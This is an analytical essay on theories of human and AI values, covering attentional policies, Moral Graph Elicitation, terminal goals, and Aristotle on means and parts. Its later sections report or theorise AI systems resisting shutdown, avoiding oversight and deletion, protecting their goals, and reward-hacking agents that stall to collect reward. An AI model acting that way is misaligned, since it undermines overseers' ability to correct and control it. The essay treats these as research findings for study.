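This doesn't avoid the old distinction as neatly as Edelman hoped. A woman might cycle to work because it is cheap, keeps her fit, gets her past the traffic and saves her from looking for a parking space. Her reasons are diffuse and she may never check on any of them, but she might be glad to give up the bicycle if she could have the same benefits without it. By Tuesday in Edelman's story, he could also hardly imagine a good life without honesty between friends. His definition in this draft leaves out that change, although it seems to be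 the more important one.

The requirement of attention causes a different problem, which Edelman raises himself. Carla is vulnerable with her friends without thinking about it. She would say this has many benefits, but she has no attentional policy, so on his account it isn't one of her values. Edelman replies that for every person like Carla, someone else will still have to attend to being vulnerable, so a survey of many people would find the value. That is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what Carla values. A person's record may omit kindness or honesty because it comes so easily to them.

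### The driver, the employee and the friend

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) puts the account in a form an interviewer could use. His example of an attentional policy is looking for witty things to say to colleagues. By the time he chooses between a quip and silence, he has already decided to direct his attention to finding quips, and that decision produced the options. He thinks this earlier decision reveals more about him than the final choice does.

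An interviewer should first check that the person really has the policy. Someone who claims to look for chances to be vulnerable should be able to recall several recent ones, including some she didn't take. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman says he doesn't try to be vulnerable when he's giving directions to a stranger or when he's with his dad.

He then compares three people. A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash. An employee is careful with his speech because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. The third person opened up to a friend about a struggle, with much the same results as in the earlier story, and then decided to be more honest with friends.

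All three can point to benefits. For the driver and the employee, the benefits show that the policy works, which Edelman calls an instrumental judgement. The honest friend treats them as evidence for a larger claim, that honesty is part of a good friendship or at least naturally belongs with it. Edelman describes this as a constitutive judgement, one about parts and wholes rather than causes and effects. To make one, a person might ask whether friendships without honesty are impossible or in some way lesser.

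So Edelman has returned to the kind of distinction he had doubted, but with "constitutive" in place of "intrinsic". He can now say that someone values honesty as part of friendship without claiming that honesty would be good in isolation. The change also raises a problem about means that are also parts of an end, like the sugar in Tenen's cake.

Edelman thinks people make constitutive judgements partly to save effort. Once a person has concluded that friendship and honesty go together, she doesn't have to weigh the pros and cons of honesty every time she sees a friend. Her conclusion is also harder to overturn. A small change in the facts, such as a more tolerant boss, would give the employee a reason to stop being careful, but the friend would reconsider only if she came to think she had been wrong about the overall pattern.

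### Taking the benefits away

The test for telling the two judgements apart begins with an open question about why it is wise to attend to this thing in this situation. The driver will give one reason, or a few that all point to the same outcome, which is that she stays alive. The honest friend will tend to give several unconnected reasons and feel that she has only begun to discover the benefits.

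The interviewer then checks whether these are the person's only reasons by asking them to imagine that the reasons no longer apply. Suppose the driver learned that she would crash anyway, or the employee learned that his wording would not affect whether he was fired. Suppose the friend could get the closeness and the help by magic, without opening up to anyone. Edelman asks whether they would then attend to something else and consider themselves better off.

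These are two questions, because the driver has lost the benefit and the friend has it guaranteed, and the answers can differ. A gardener might keep tending her roses if she knew they would flourish without her, because she likes looking after them, but stop if she knew frost would kill them all next week. Taking the benefit away is therefore the harsher version of the test. Edelman passes it in a story about hiring. He had begun to choose teammates who were excited about the same long-term trends as he was, and his teams seemed more likely to stay together and had new kinds of conversation. He says he would hire this way even if he knew the teams wouldn't last or something would block those conversations.

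The next question is whether the person would hand the task to a clone of herself, or automate it. The driver would presumably let the clone watch the road. The honest friend would not want the clone to tell her friends how she was feeling. Like the helicopter in ACT's story, the clone shows whether the person wants to do the thing herself. But this test excludes some people who care about something for its own sake. A woman who looks out for litter along a river because she loves the river might gladly have a clone help. Her policy is instrumental, as the test implies, but the river matters to her as an end, and a record of policies alone has no obvious place for that.

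Finally, Edelman asks where the person's attention goes. While choosing his words, the employee may also watch his boss to see whether his care is working. The friend attends only to being honest, without worrying about what it will achieve.

Edelman reports that these conditions "almost always coincide". He doesn't say how many people he interviewed, how they answered or whether anyone else judged the answers. His appendix has a heading for an interview transcript, but the only text under it is a note that this is still to be done.

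In some cases the conditions would give conflicting answers. A theatre nurse counting swabs after an operation has one reason for doing it and would gladly leave it to a machine, but she gives the count her whole attention. A daughter who sits with her sick father may also give just one reason, that he is her father, and keep checking whether his breathing has improved, but she would not send a clone. Such people may be rare among those Edelman talked to, but we can't tell without data. The test also has no rule for deciding which answer to trust when they conflict.

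### Janet's job

Edelman wanted the test to show which choices express a person's values. His example is Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says that the job is the only way her kids can eat, that she would feel crushing guilt if she didn't go, and that she might lose the children. She also says that she believes in taking responsibility for her family and that this is the way to do it.

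Janet may have had two attentional policies while looking for work. One was to look for any job that would feed the children, and the other was to look for ways to take responsibility. Edelman doesn't report her answers to the whole test, but we can fill in some plausible ones.

| Question | Looking for any job that would feed the children | Looking for ways to take responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
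| Why is this wise? | The children will eat and stay with her. | She has several reasons, such as being someone the children can rely on and feeling like a proper parent. |
| What if the children were fed and safe whatever she did? | She would stop looking and be relieved. | She would still look, perhaps by helping more with their schoolwork. |
| Would she give it to a clone? | Yes, she would send the clone to work. | No, she would not want the clone to raise them. |
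| Where is her attention? | Partly on whether the money will last the month | On what her family needs from her |

Given these answers, taking responsibility is one of Janet's values, but it may not have led her to this job. To find out whether it did, Edelman would ask her to list the options she considered. If responsibility guided her search, he expects her to have found a wide variety of ways to exercise it. If she was only trying to feed the children, the list should be narrower.

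This step seems unreliable in the cases where it matters most. How many options a person considers depends on how many she has. A mother with two small children, no car and one employer within walking distance might list few options even if responsibility guided everything she did. A richer mother with the same values could consider part-time work, a move nearer to her parents or a year at home.

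Edelman suggests that economists and designers should count only meaningful choices, those that express a person's values, when working out what benefits people. If Janet was desperate, he would say that she prefers not this job but a situation in which she could choose by her values. She surely would prefer that, but she would still be worse off if the company closed tomorrow, and a calculation that ignored her choice would miss this. Edelman proposes asking people like Janet whether they wish their options had been different, although he admits he isn't sure how to include the answers.

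### Moral Graph Elicitation

Chatbots let researchers conduct such interviews on a large scale, which Edelman did not claim was possible when he wrote in 2021. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use a chatbot for the interviews in Moral Graph Elicitation and want the results to guide how AI models behave.

Klingefjord and colleagues take their starting definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Taylor thought that people use their values as a language for evaluating options, so that one option looks noble and another mundane. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend. She wants a restaurant that is open and that allows the kind of intimacy she values. Only the intimacy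 counts as a value, because whether a restaurant is open has nothing to do with what she wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish".

The example is persuasive, but intimacy also helps two friends to reconnect. It counts as more than a means only if we see it as part of reconnecting, or as something she would want from the evening anyway. In a footnote, Klingefjord and colleagues concede that these distinctions are a bit vague and say that a proper defence of the intrinsic–instrumental distinction is beyond the scope of their paper. Their procedure relies on that distinction, which one of its designers had earlier doubted.

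They then refine Taylor's definition. Attentional policies are now the criteria a person attends to when choosing. A policy is constitutive if it isn't merely instrumental to the choice and the person sees attending to it as part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of situation.

The honest friend now has to think that attending to honesty is part of living well, whereas the 2021 definition required her to think only that honesty was part of good friendship. This brings the account close to Watson's, though it also keeps something like Bratman's policies. The student who chose music over nursing would have a musician's values on this account, because she looks for chances to play and regards doing so as part of her good life. But the definition may exclude some of the professional values that Edelman had wanted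 to include. A chemist might regard careful doubt as essential to good science and have no opinion about whether it is part of living well.

### The interview and the card

Participants choose one of three messages a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Participants say what ChatGPT should consider when it responds, and a GPT-4 chatbot questions them about their answer.

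Klingefjord and colleagues found that people usually begin with goals, norms, rules or slogans, so they gave the chatbot four strategies for getting from these to attentional policies. It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when she makes similar choices guided by the value she seems to be describing. If she replies with a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible. If she can't answer, it can ask about a time when she lived by the value. If she can't think of one, it can ask what someone she admires would attend to.

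Once the chatbot has a list of policies, it has instructions to check that they are constitutive for the participant and not merely instrumental. Klingefjord and colleagues describe this use of the instrumental test in one sentence and give the exact prompts only in their online code. Their account of the interview doesn't mention clones or benefits that arrive by magic, so readers can't tell how closely the check follows Edelman's earlier questions.

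The chatbot then writes a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of policies, and the participant can ask for changes until she is satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that describe kinds of honesty. Someone with the card "Epistemic Humility" attends to doubts about her own claims and to the line between fact and speculation. Someone with "Honest Exchange" attends to how the other person might misunderstand, and someone with "Embodied Authenticity" attends to whether the words feel true as she says them. In his talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord says that a card's title and summary are "not super important" and that the policies are what matter.

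The cards make it easier to see whether two people mean the same thing by honesty, but they are less good at showing that a policy passed the check. One line on the "Honest Exchange" card is about finding precise phrasings so that the other person can engage with what the speaker means. The employee with the strict boss also looks for precise phrasings so that his boss will understand what he means. His card could read the same way, because it would list what he attends to but not what he would do if the threat of being fired went away.

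### The trial

Klingefjord and colleagues ran the founding study of the procedure themselves, with support from an OpenAI grant programme, and one of them, Lowe, worked at OpenAI for most of the project. They recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

Almost all participants (97%) produced a values card. When a new card matched another participant's, the software showed the new participant the existing card and asked how well it represented her. After matching cards were merged, 85 distinct values remained.

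Participants also compared values by reading three short stories, written by GPT-4, about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and saying whether the person had become wiser. In one, someone who has relied on discipline and routine talks with a friend about astronomy, spends hours reading about it and decides that curiosity works better. The researchers use "wiser" to mean that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else.

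If a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The 85 values and the 100 links between them make up the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values, so it can win without getting the most votes.

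In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed participants where their own value was placed in the graph, between one others had judged wiser and one others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. Two comparison groups of 300 people used Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on them. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant.

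These are good results for a short conversation with a chatbot about abortion or a riot. They show that people were willing to take part and mostly liked their cards, but they are little evidence that the check works. A chatbot that keeps asking questions until it can write a card will nearly always write one, even if the participant hasn't described a value. People may also feel well represented by a sympathetic summary of their goals. The comparison with Pol.is doesn't show whether the check works either, because voting on strangers' statements differs from a personal interview in many ways. A more informative study would be to give half the participants the same interview without the check and see whether their cards contained more goals and rules.

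Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the cards apply beyond the scenario that produced them by asking participants which of several cards would be wise to use in their own scenario. Participants selected cards from the same scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. The result is suggestive but open to other explanations, because the software picked popular and recent cards and showed each person the six closest to their own value. Any cards they saw from other scenarios therefore already resembled something they cared about.

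They also looked for signs that the graph brings out expertise. In 60 of the conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22%, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' comparisons, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This fits the idea that experience counts, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

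Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed only Americans and don't know how far a convincing story from GPT-4 can sway people's judgements about wisdom. They also note that in some situations the best values for an AI model may differ from the best ones for a human being. A good human therapist and a good AI system might need to attend to different things in the same conversation.

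### What followed

At the time of the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a new, larger moral graph. In 2024, Edelman and Klingefjord released the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model trained instead on artificial conversations about harmful, difficult or exploratory questions. To produce these conversations, the developers had a language model reason about each user's situation and suggest what it would be wise to attend to. The budget was probably modest, since Klingefjord's *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for fine-tuning an open model on synthetic data, raised $5,550.

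WiseLLama labels parts of its answers with attentional policies. For example, a sentence about the rush of extreme sports carries a label about feeling fully alive. The labels show which considerations the model associates with each passage, but they don't prove that those considerations produced it. Because the policies came from a language model and not from interviews, WiseLLama can't show whether the values people give in interviews are a good basis for training. The Meaning Alignment Institute notes that no paper accompanies the model.

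Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) later broadened the theory in *Full-Stack Alignment*, where they argued that AI systems and the institutions around them need "thick models of value". They contrast these with preference rankings, which leave out people's reasons, and with plain text, which lets anything count as a value. A list of principles for a chatbot, for example, can include "The AI should be fun". A thick model restricts what can count as a value but leaves open which values people should hold, much as a grammar restricts how sentences are formed but leaves open what people say.

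Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction, which designers can combine. Designers can limit values to a certain topic or format, as Moral Graph Elicitation does by asking for criteria that are part of living well. They can require a connection to real life, such as a value having come from grappling with an actual moral situation. They can ask whether a value is fit for some basic purpose, as honesty seems to be because it remains useful to different people in different circumstances. Or they can accept a value only if it improves on another, by correcting a mistake in it or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should come first.

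Their example of a criterion the first restriction would exclude is "acquiring wealth", which they call merely instrumental. For most people it is, but Langton's miser loves money for its own sake and might sincerely regard watching his savings grow as part of living well. If designers exclude wealth because of its topic, they begin to decide which values people may hold. If they exclude it only when a person wants it for something else, they have to ask why he wants it, and the approach again depends on how well the instrumental test works.

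The theory has developed since the trial with 500 Americans, but the evidence has not. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and use that trial as their case study. They report that 89% of participants agreed that both the process and the output were fair, but the original question asked only whether participants' own value had ended up in a fair position. They list as open questions whether values expressed as attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways the people who expressed them would endorse, and whether the procedure would work with larger and more diverse populations.

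The Meaning Alignment Institute published posts about model character, markets and a social app between August 2023 and February 2026, but none of their titles mentions a second moral-graph trial. No independent group appears to have repeated the first one either.

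## Terminal goals in the theory of AI agents

Much of the theory of AI agents does not use attentional policies. Theorists instead describe an agent by its terminal goals, the outcomes it pursues for their own sake, and treat its other aims as means to them. On this view, an agent's values are its terminal goals. A goal is called "terminal" because the chain of reasons stops there. The agent may never be able to complete it, as with a program that aims to win as many chess games as possible.

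Winning at chess is an unusually clear example of a terminal goal. Van Roy (2025) observes in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that a player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as doing so helps win the game. If we ignore draws, we can therefore represent everything the player values in the game by assigning 1 to winning positions, −1 to losing positions and 0 to all others.

### Deriving means from ends

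Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the distinction with decision theory in a 2007 essay, "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values". A utility function U gives each outcome a number, and the agent's beliefs give the probability of each outcome o if it takes an action a. The expected utility of the action is

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Terminal values appear in U. Instrumental values belong to actions, and the agent works them out from U and its beliefs.

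Suppose a mother gives her son's recovery from an infection a utility of 1 and continued illness 0. She thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering this week with an antibiotic and a 60% chance with rest alone, so the antibiotic has an expected utility of 0.9 and rest 0.6. If a test then shows that he has a virus, the antibiotic's expected utility falls to 0.6 and she has no reason to give it to him, though she still gives his recovery a utility of 1.

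### The robot on the stairs

Most tasks take many steps, and an agent may collect reward at each one. AI researchers distinguish the reward for being in a state now from the state's "value", which is the reward the agent can expect from then on. The word is confusing because philosophers would call much of this "value" instrumental.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state process to show what happens when a designer confuses the two quantities. The paper's states are abstract, but we can picture a delivery robot. Each minute the robot waits at the depot, a parcel has a one in ten chance of arriving. When one arrives, the robot spends a minute carrying it upstairs and a minute handing it over, then returns to the depot. Waiting earns 0, carrying earns −1 because it wears out the motors, and handing over earns 25. The robot can also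 stand on the stairs with the parcel indefinitely, earning −1 a minute.

If the robot delivers every parcel, a full round takes 12 minutes on average and earns 24, or 2 a minute. From the stairs, it will earn 24 in the next two minutes, compared with 4 in an average two minutes. Being on the stairs is therefore worth 20 more than being at the depot.

| | Waiting | Carrying | Handing over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
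| Reward | 0 | −1 | 25 |
| Value, compared with waiting | 0 | 20 | 23 |

Carrying has the lowest reward but nearly the highest value. Suppose the designer uses the bottom row as the rewards. Delivering then earns 43 every 12 minutes, or about 3.6 a minute, while standing on the stairs earns 20 a minute. A robot that maximises its average reward will pick up its first parcel, stop on the stairs and stay there. By the designer's real standard, it earns −1 a minute, the worst possible result.

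A smaller mistake can have the same effect. If the designer gets the other rewards right but sets the reward for carrying at 3, the robot earns 3 a minute by standing still and only about 2.3 by delivering. With a reward of 2, delivering is still slightly better. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing leads to the worst result once the final reward is large enough and the chance to earn it rare enough. The rarer that chance, the smaller the mistake that can mislead the agent. Their example is a bonus worth a twentieth of the final reward, but by the same arithmetic this misleads the agent only if its chance of leaving the waiting state is below 1 in 19 at each step. A bonus of that size would do no harm in the parcel example.

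Designers can make this mistake without noticing when they learn rewards from people's choices. Someone who watches two short clips will probably prefer the one in which the robot picks up a parcel, because a delivery should follow. The standard method assumes that she is comparing only the rewards earned within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state, and choose by the value of the state each step leads to, the method learns the bottom row of the table, up to a constant. With longer clips it learns a mixture of the two rows. They describe an agent trained from people's choices to play the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They acknowledge that their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to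 be an exact mixture.

Van Roy describes one remedy, which is to assume that people's choices reflect both reward and value and to estimate the two separately. Another goes back to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The designer can give the robot a reward when it picks up a parcel and subtract the same amount when it hands the parcel over, so that the robot gains nothing by waiting on the stairs.

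An interviewer who records a means as a value creates the same danger. If an AI system treated punctuality as one of the stage manager's ends, it might cut every scene that could delay the start.

### What the view explains

In a theory of terminal goals, we can test whether an agent values something as an end by changing that thing, holding everything else about the outcome fixed, and seeing whether the utility changes. This is the most exact form of the instrumental test.

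The theory also handles trade-offs. If an agent gives saving a painting a utility of 10, saving a manuscript 6 and losing both 0, it will give up a guaranteed rescue of the manuscript for a 70% chance of saving the painting, but not for a 50% chance. Anderson's account of love, respect and use provides no such figures. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that utilities can represent an agent's preferences in this way if those preferences meet four conditions. Roughly, the agent can rank any two options, it prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C, its preferences vary smoothly with probability, and adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which it prefers.

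The best argument for the view may be that it explains why very different agents would seek similar means. Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, because it can't win games while it is off. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, but that most final goals would give an agent reason to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve its thinking and technology, and acquire resources. We could therefore predict some of a capable agent's behavior without knowing its final goal.

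There are exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to shut itself down. Marklund and colleagues point out that even this agent could go wrong if its designer rewarded steps towards shutdown, because it might stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

As an account of people, the view leaves out much of what earlier theories tried to explain. Watson's squash player wants to hit his opponent but sees no value in it. On this view, either hitting him has some utility for the player or the player isn't acting as an ideal agent would. The theory also has no way to distinguish a joiner's attitude to his chisel from his love for his son, except by what each contributes to the outcomes he wants.

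### Values that name no end state

The honest friend in Edelman's story looks for ways to be honest when she is with her friends. No state of the world would complete this policy, and she isn't trying to produce as much honesty as possible. If she were, she might lie to one friend to get two others to be honest with each other.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a utility function records only the result. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of several values, weighs these evaluations where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't complete the weighing. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom may prefer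 neither. She isn't indifferent either, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the choice. A utility function can't represent this, because it must rank one option above the other or rank them equally.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a danger in giving an AI assistant a single utility function that covers every task. If its reward depends on the task its user has set, and it maximises the total over all tasks, it has an incentive to persuade the user to set easier ones. They suggest an agent that ranks outcomes within a given sequence of tasks but has no preference between sequences. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and they don't claim that a single utility function always makes an agent unsafe. More broadly, they propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant.

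Later work in this direction includes the "thick models of value" of Edelman and colleagues. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context* summarises this research and describes its aim as fitting AI to the roles of participant, collaborator or advisor in good human practices and institutions. It attributes many classical alignment problems to "a type error about human values", the assumption that designers can separate values from such practices and write them down as goals or utilities. It estimates that only about five people work on this full time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while using AI systems. Designers who judge a system only by how well it satisfies its users' preferences therefore can't tell whether it respects its users or changes what they want.

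A utility theorist could reply that we should give manipulation a low utility. That seems right, but the designer would then have to specify which ways of influencing people count as manipulation, and describing what people end up wanting would not be enough to do that.

### Can every policy count as maximising something?

A more general reply is that any consistent policy maximises some function. We can give a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the honest friend follows her policy whenever it applies, and 0 to every other history. Under this function, she maximises utility, and following the policy is her terminal goal.

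The redescription is correct, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it applies to any behaviour. Even an "agent" that does nothing maximises some function. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits perfectly, but we can't use it to predict what she will buy tomorrow.

We can test whether a redescription is informative by using it to predict behavior in a new situation. Suppose one delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for each minute it carries a parcel, and another gets a reward of 2. When parcels arrive every ten minutes on average, both robots deliver every parcel. If parcels start arriving every twenty minutes, the first robot will keep delivering, but the second will stop on the stairs with its parcel, because standing there earns 2 a minute and delivering now earns only about 1.2. The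 reward functions let us predict this difference, which we could not have learned from watching the robots at work.

The honest friend's utility function fails this test because we can't tell what utility it assigns to a new situation without first working out what her policy would have her do. It doesn't support Bostrom's predictions either. If she wanted as many honest conversations as possible, she would have reason to stay alive and make more friends. But if her utility is 1 whenever she follows her policy with the friends she has, it is also 1 if she has no friends.

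This also shows a gap in the account of values as policies. A person who valued honesty in friendship would normally mind losing all her friends, so she must also care about having friends, which looks much more like an outcome she wants to bring about. People may well have both policies and terminal goals, and the redescription is most useful for the terminal goals.

Defenders of utility theory also argue that other people can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original option and less money. This is a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that it isn't a reason to rank every option, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down.

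### Measuring terminal goals in language models

Developers don't write a utility function over outcomes into a language model, but researchers can try to infer one from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. The fit was better for larger models, and the largest had circular preferences in less than 1% of the cases sampled.

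Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They designed 20 small processes, each with two starting states, two end states and the probabilities of getting from each starting state to each end state. Suppose hard work gives a 70% chance of promotion and coasting gives 20%. If a model's utility for promotion is 10 and for no promotion 0, its utilities for hard work and coasting should be about 7 and 2. The gap between the models' actual utilities and this pattern shrank substantially as models got larger. It stayed large when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

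This comparison shows that the pattern doesn't fit just any set of probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the models derive the utility of hard work from the utility of promotion. People write approvingly of both, so a model could have learned to rank each highly without connecting the two, and its utilities might fit the pattern almost as well. A more direct test would be to guarantee promotion whether or not someone works hard, and see whether the model still preferred hard work.

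*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports something closer to this. Models traded off success in a game against things like oversight, deletion and shutdown, and the researchers told them when they had reached the final round. A model that avoided oversight only because oversight threatened later play should have avoided it less in the final round. Instead, one model became more sensitive to oversight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's trade-offs persisted. The paper takes Gemini's behaviour as a sign of stable values, but a model trained to avoid any mention of deletion might respond in the same way.

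The evidence on Bostrom's predictions is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that models moderately favoured outcomes that would give them non-coercive power, but this preference didn't grow with model size, and larger models generally disliked coercive power more. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences had reversed. This resembles the prediction that agents will protect their goals, although the researchers note that it doesn't show models actively resisting change. The most capable models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

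A model's choices may also look more or less coherent depending on how researchers ask. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce six models' numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. The models gave persistently different answers to different types of question. They were judging on behalf of people described to them, so this doesn't directly contradict the finding about models' own preferences.

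Even a coherent ranking need not be a set of goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but naming a painting takes no effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work better for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won, either one the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models, which didn't know which outcome was on offer, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no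 better than chance.

The models could have done better work, since pieces written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The sponsor also had some effect. When the prize would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which no sponsor was mentioned. A model might still act on its ranking if it believed the prize was real or could bring about the outcome itself. But the models' rankings didn't explain their behavior in this experiment, as terminal goals are supposed to.

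## Can the instrumental test tell a means from a part?

A theory of terminal goals sorts what an agent does into outcomes it wants and steps that bring those outcomes about. Some things people do for an end are neither. A golfer putts for the sake of her round of golf, but the putt doesn't bring the round about, because it is part of the round. Buying her putter, which she also did for the sake of golf, was an ordinary means.

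In *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (first published in 1974), Ackrill (1980) uses golf to explain how Aristotle can hold that people choose some activities both as ends in themselves and for the sake of eudaimonia. The word is usually translated as "happiness", but Ackrill takes it to mean something like the best possible life. If "for the sake of" always introduced a means, Aristotle would be treating courage, for example, partly as a tool for producing eudaimonia. But putting is itself playing golf, though not all of it, and golfing can similarly be part of having a good holiday. A person can therefore golf for the sake of her holiday without treating golf as a means to it. Ackrill likewise reads eudaimonia as a life that includes these activities, not a reward for it.

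Putting is a constitutive means to golf, which means that a person does it for the sake of golf and it is itself part of golf. She may or may not also value it for its own sake. One golfer may love putting, while another may dread it and wish the rules let her pick up the ball once it reached the green. For both of them putting is part of golf and not a cause of it, but only the first values it as an end.

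Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, draws the same line between causes and constituents. A cloak is a causal means of keeping warm, and a drug is a causal means of relieving pain. Both ends are specific and settled before anyone looks for the means. A constituent is something whose existence counts as achieving the end, in part or in full. People often have to look for constituents because their ends are vague. Someone who wants an enjoyable holiday may be able to afford any flight she likes and still not know what would count as one. If she settles on a week of golf with her sister, she has made the end more specific.

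An interviewer can easily mistake a part of an end for a means to it. Suppose a man says he wants to take his grandson fishing, and when the interviewer asks what good thing that would make possible, he says "a good retirement". The interviewer would be wrong to record the retirement as the end and drop the fishing as a means to it, because the fishing may be most of what the man has in mind by a good retirement. An interviewer who leads people from particular answers to general ones can therefore discard the more informative answer.

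Scholars disagree about how much of this Aristotle would accept. *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action* (Sapkota, 2016) contrasts Terence Irwin's reading with Jessica Moss's. Irwin thinks people discover the constituents of happiness by deliberating about what promotes it, while Moss thinks habit and character supply the goal. But Moss also takes "things toward the end" to include more than instrumental means. On her reading, a person who already aims to act well still has to work out what would be generous in a particular situation.

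Outside games, it is also unclear what makes one thing part of another. The rules of golf make putting part of it, but friendship has no such rules. White (1995), in *Conflicting Parts of Happiness in Aristotle's Ethics*, finds talk of "parts" of happiness somewhat unclear, though intelligible, and denies that calling things parts of happiness brings them into harmony. A person's own good and her duties to other people can conflict even if both are parts of her happiness. *Intrinsically Valued Parts of Happiness* questions whether Aristotle's word for "activity" can cover an activity made up of other activities. When someone tells Edelman that honesty is part of friendship, he can't check this as he could check a claim about golf. But he needs less than that, because in a footnote he limits the claim to what makes a relationship good for the person he is asking.

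### Older versions of the test

Aristotle argued that people choose honour, pleasure, understanding and the virtues for themselves, because they would choose them even if nothing resulted. This is a version of the instrumental test. Richardson (1992) thinks that such counterfactuals show how an end guides action more than where its value comes from. On his reading, people have two reasons to seek pleasure and virtue, for themselves and for what they contribute to eudaimonia, and either reason would be enough alone. A cellist who loves playing and also needs the fee may carry on when the fee stops. That shows she had another reason to play, but it doesn't show that she never cared about the money.

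Some virtuous actions fail Aristotle's version of the test. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, points out that Aristotle also describes virtuous actions as being for the sake of further ends, since nobody would go into battle or give away much of what they own without one. A soldier who would stay home if the city were safe may still think that fighting bravely for it is a fine thing to do.

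G. E. Moore proposed a more drastic test in *Principia Ethica* (1903). To find out whether something is good in itself, we imagine it existing in isolation and ask whether its existence would still be good. He compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth, supposed that nobody would ever see either, and concluded that it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. This test removes all of a thing's results at once, including those nobody has thought to list.

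Considering a thing in isolation also removes its surroundings. Honesty between friends can't exist without friends, and a putt that isn't part of a round may be worth nothing even to a golfer who loves putting. Moore knew that isolation could mislead in this way, because he held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In his best-known example, awareness of a beautiful object is worth far more than the object with nobody aware of it, or than mere awareness by itself. Something that seems worthless in isolation may therefore contribute a great deal to a whole without being a means to it.

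In the same book, Moore gives a more useful criterion for separating parts from means. A means is necessary only because the laws of nature happen to require it, so the same good could exist without it if those laws were different. But a whole could not exist without its part under any laws. Magic might give the golfer fresh air, company and a pleasant tiredness without her touching a club, but it couldn't give her a round of golf that way.

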